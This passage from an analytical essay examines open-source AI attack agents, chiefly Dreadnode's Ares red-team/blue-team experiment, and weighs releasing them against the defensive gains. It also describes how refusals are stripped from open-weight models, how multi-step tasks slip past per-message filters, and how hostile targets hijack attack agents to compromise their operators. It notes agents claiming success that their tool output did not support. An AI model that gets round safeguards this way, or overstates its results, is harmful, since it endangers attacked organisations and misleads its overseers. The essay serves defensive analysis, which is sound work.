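Other people have also built many attack agents. Hadrian, a company that sells security testing, counted 70 open-source AI attack tools as of March 2026, compared with fewer than five from before GPT-4 (*The AI offensive security boom*, 2026). Villager, a widely circulated tool from a Chinese company, uses a DeepSeek model to automate whole attacks, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities from malicious users.

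Pearce and Landers predicted correctly, but their prediction is a much better reason to study attack agents than to release them. If criminals will have such agents anyway, defenders need to know what the agents can do. A team can learn this by building an agent in its own laboratory, and it gives criminals very little if it reports its findings to software makers.

The case for releasing the agent also depends on criminals already having something as good. If they do, the release does little harm, but if they would otherwise have needed another year, defenders lose that year to prepare. The argument that someone else will do it anyway is also partly self-fulfilling, because every developer can say it about the others.

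Dreadnode has released tools as well as studied them. ThreatCluster's *New Open Source Tools Enhance AI Defense Against Cyber Threats*, a summary of the company's announcement, describes two of them, the DreadGOAD practice network and Ares. In Ares, a red team of AI agents attacks the network while a blue team investigates. Dozens of free attack tools are already available, so Ares probably adds little to what a criminal can get. But that depends on how good its attackers are compared with the other tools, which the founders don't address in their argument.

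Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, start from similar premises but reach a narrower conclusion. They expect agents to make it profitable for criminals to attack small and obscure targets that were never worth a skilled person's time. They therefore want defenders to build the strongest attackers they can, but to run them only in audited cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems where every action leaves a record. Developers would test each version's abilities to decide where it may operate. They would use the records to build defensive agents that detect and repair flaws, and would release only those agents. By this standard, Dreadnode should have published the practice network and the blue team but not the red team.

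But defensive work can also help attackers. A software maker often publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Even a defensive agent that only writes fixes would therefore give attackers clues to the flaws. Shipping updates faster would reduce this risk more than keeping attack agents in the laboratory.

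### What Ares taught a defender

Dreadnode's strongest evidence that offence drives defence is an experiment with Ares. Two Dreadnode researchers, Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen, presented the work without Pearce at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. One attendee's guide to the talks, *black hat usa 2026*, lists theirs as "Catch Me If You Can: AI Investigators Hunting Autonomous Attackers".

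Grace and Wendiggensen said that AI models are visibly better at attack than at defence because attacks are easier to grade. A flag check shows whether an attack worked, and Zhuo and colleagues point out that such clear results make attack well suited to training by trial and reward. A defender has to establish what happened, in what order, and what needs fixing. Two investigators might find the same compromised account, but one might miss how the attacker got in. Judging an investigation usually takes an expert, so good tests of defence are scarce, and good training data is even scarcer.

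In an ordinary security exercise, people plan the attack and list in advance what the defenders should notice. That list is useless against an AI attacker that takes a different route every time. Records of real attacks on companies are varied enough, but someone has to find the attack among a huge amount of innocent activity.

Ares compares the blue team's account of an attack with what the red team verifiably did, including anything nobody had planned. The red team attacks the practice network, and conventional software, rather than a language model, determines what it achieved from the output of its tools. If an agent says it has taken over the network but the output doesn't support this, Ares ignores the claim. The blue team sees only logs and alerts, roughly what a company's security staff would have, and has limits on its time and how much it can read.

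An unpredictable attacker also makes progress hard to measure. If the blue team scores higher after a change, the change may have worked or that day's attack may have been easier. Ares therefore stores each attack and can replay its logs at the original speed. This lets the researchers test the old and new versions of the blue team on the same attack, and a replay takes far fewer resources than a live network.

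The first blue team scored badly and broke down during investigations. Two or three broad searches of the Windows logs could return 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, and the team lost track of what it was investigating. A leading model could take two or three minutes to answer, by which time the attack had moved on. The team also tended to stop after finding one compromised account.

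The researchers then had the blue team improve itself over six cycles. After each set of tests, it received its score, looked for its mistakes, and rewrote its own instructions and its tools' code. The researchers kept some attacks out of this process to check whether the improvements carried over to them.

| Measure | Attacks used for improvement | Held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 55% to 75% | 54% to 72% |
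| Timeline accuracy | 17% to 72% | 20% to 68% |
| Attack techniques identified | 42% to 58% | 25% to 62% |
| Signs of compromise identified | 65% to 73% | 45% to 65% |

The held-out scores rose about as much, and they matter most because the blue team could have tailored itself to the other attacks. The biggest gain was in putting events in the right order. Grace and Wendiggensen attributed it to one change, which was that the blue team began to guess where the attacker would go next, so being behind the attacker mattered less. The average cost of an investigation also fell by about a quarter, from around $2.13.

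On held-out attacks, the overall score rose by 18 points, less than any of the other three measures. If the overall score is a weighted average of its parts, a part not covered by those measures must have improved by less than 18 points, and may have got worse. The most likely candidate is the quality of the evidence behind the blue team's findings, which Ares also scores.

The held-out attacks looked quite different from the rest, but they took place in the same laboratory. Dreadnode estimates that the laboratory can produce about 240,000 distinct attacks, but it gets that number by multiplying some 300 routes by several kinds of variation, so the attacks have much more in common than one would expect from the total. A real company's logs also contain many harmless actions by employees that look suspicious. A blue team that does well on cleaner logs might overwhelm the security staff with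 false alarms.

Ares's blue team doesn't stop attacks, either. It investigates them and suggests repairs for others to carry out. In one demonstration, the red team took control of part of the network in under seven minutes and finished in 34 minutes, with the agents costing $8.41 to run. The blue team detected 91% of the red team's actions but mistook some thefts of login details for routine activity. That detection rate is good for finding out afterwards what happened, but detection may come too late for a company whose attacker needs only seven minutes. Replays can't show whether a faster response would have helped, because a recorded attacker doesn't react to the defence.

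Even so, the experiment supports the founders' third premise better than anything they told Decibel. The blue team improved because it had a capable AI attacker to learn from. The experiment didn't measure how much the same attacker would help a criminal.

### What criminals gain

Quartz reports that in October 2025 Dreadnode built a prototype showing that malware can make its own decisions using an AI model already on the victim's computer. The prototype needed more help from its makers than they had hoped, and most computers then lacked the hardware to run such a model well. Publishing a warning like this gives defenders time to prepare for an attack they haven't yet faced, but it also shows criminals that the idea is worth pursuing.

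Skill has been a bigger obstacle for most would-be criminals than a lack of ideas. RAND, an American research institute, gave people eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 to solve a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody, even with a technical background, solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved each in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

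The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. But they ran the agent themselves, so the claim about novices is an inference from how little they had to do. The inference is reasonable, though a real novice may choose the wrong target or not realise that something has gone wrong. One model also used progress that a different model had already made on a target, so at least one result took less work than it should have. Nobody was defending the targets during the tests. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need people actively defending the systems, and that tests of attack alone leave out whatever AI is doing for defenders.

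Claude Code normally runs on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic can look for misuse and close accounts. Nobody can do this to a criminal who uses an open-weight model. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models therefore gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare. Lee and Barry (2026) give the latest estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown since July.

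A model can be well behind the leaders and still be dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the model carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, did not penalize setting off alarms, and was built with a way through, so the result applies to small, badly protected companies, of which there are many.

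Price also matters if most attempts fail. UK AISI estimated that a long run on one of these simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two, but a criminal could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

### Why refusals don't prevent this

Commercial models turn down many requests to attack computer systems. SaferAI, a nonprofit that tests models, couldn't finish its cyber tests on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

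Anyone who has a model's weights can undo the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests. The company behind a closed model can also screen requests, ban users and fix weaknesses, but these measures don't stop a criminal who runs a model on their own machine, or malware that uses a model on the victim's machine. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who host it themselves can get around its safeguards. Making the next version refuse more often wouldn't change the copies people already have.

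RAND's result came from a commercial model, so open weights don't explain it. The likely reason is that capture-the-flag challenges are a legitimate exercise, and a model can't easily distinguish a student's request from a criminal's. Zhuo and colleagues add that an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, so a filter that checks one message at a time will miss it.

Strict refusals can also shut out defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in the summer of 2026. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

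### Which defenders benefit?

Papadatos's hospital is the harder case for Pearce and Landers, because knowing about an attack doesn't protect an organisation that has nobody to act on the knowledge. *Autonomous AI Hacking*, which Bruce Schneier wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron in October 2025, warns that AI could "tip the scales completely" towards attackers, who already had the advantage. It also describes a possible future in which developers find flaws before they ship a product and networks eventually repair themselves. In this account attackers gain first and defenders catch up later, though the three writers call all of it speculation.

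*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more hopeful about the eventual outcome, but expects a period of severe vulnerability before organisations have AI defences in place. It says that the strongest defensive results still come from controlled or pilot settings, as do Ares's results. Defenders may have begun to catch up. So many critical flaws were disclosed in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the risks began to materialise that month, but guesses that more people and money are now going into repairs.

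These repairs won't reach everyone at the same speed. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the dual use gap*, suggests asking who receives the defensive benefits, not only whether attackers or defenders gain more. An attacker can use one agent against thousands of weak targets, whereas each defender has to make the technology work in its own untidy network. A bank can hire people to run something like Ares and fix what it finds, but a local council or a volunteer who maintains free software probably can't, even if the download costs nothing.

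Running an attack agent can also expose the defender to attack. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, examined twelve popular open-source attack agents, none of them Dreadnode's. They took the role of someone who controls the target and wants to turn the agent against its operator. With ten of the twelve, they could compromise the operator's computer. An attack agent has to read what it finds on the target and act on it, so whoever controls the target has many chances to mislead it. A company that tests its own network faces this danger if an intruder is already inside.

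Criminals who use these agents have the same weakness, and Pasquini and colleagues have released a free tool that defends a computer by deceiving AI attackers. They advise developers to assume that the model will behave maliciously and to limit what it can reach. Those limits would also contain some accidents, such as an agent straying outside a test. Zhuo and colleagues want something similar from audited ranges, but the advice from Pasquini and colleagues is meant to protect the person running the agent.

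Some of the people building these agents discuss such questions at Offensive AI Con, an annual conference that Dreadnode co-organises. Offensive AI Con's *Call for Speakers* describes it as the first conference dedicated to offensive AI. Help Net Security's *Offensive AI Con 2026* lists policy, ethics and the responsible use of AI in attack among the conference's topics. The second conference, held near San Diego in October 2026, was invitation-only, like the first.

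In *Offensive AI Con*, a message to a security mailing list, Dave Aitel (2025) praised the first conference. He thought people listened more closely because nobody was recording the talks, and that invited guests behaved better. But he worried that the growing number of such events "locks out people who are underrepresented or not established in the industry". He singled out two talks. One had a co-presenter who was apparently 16, and the other was about an AI agent for attacking websites, which anyone can download from GitHub.
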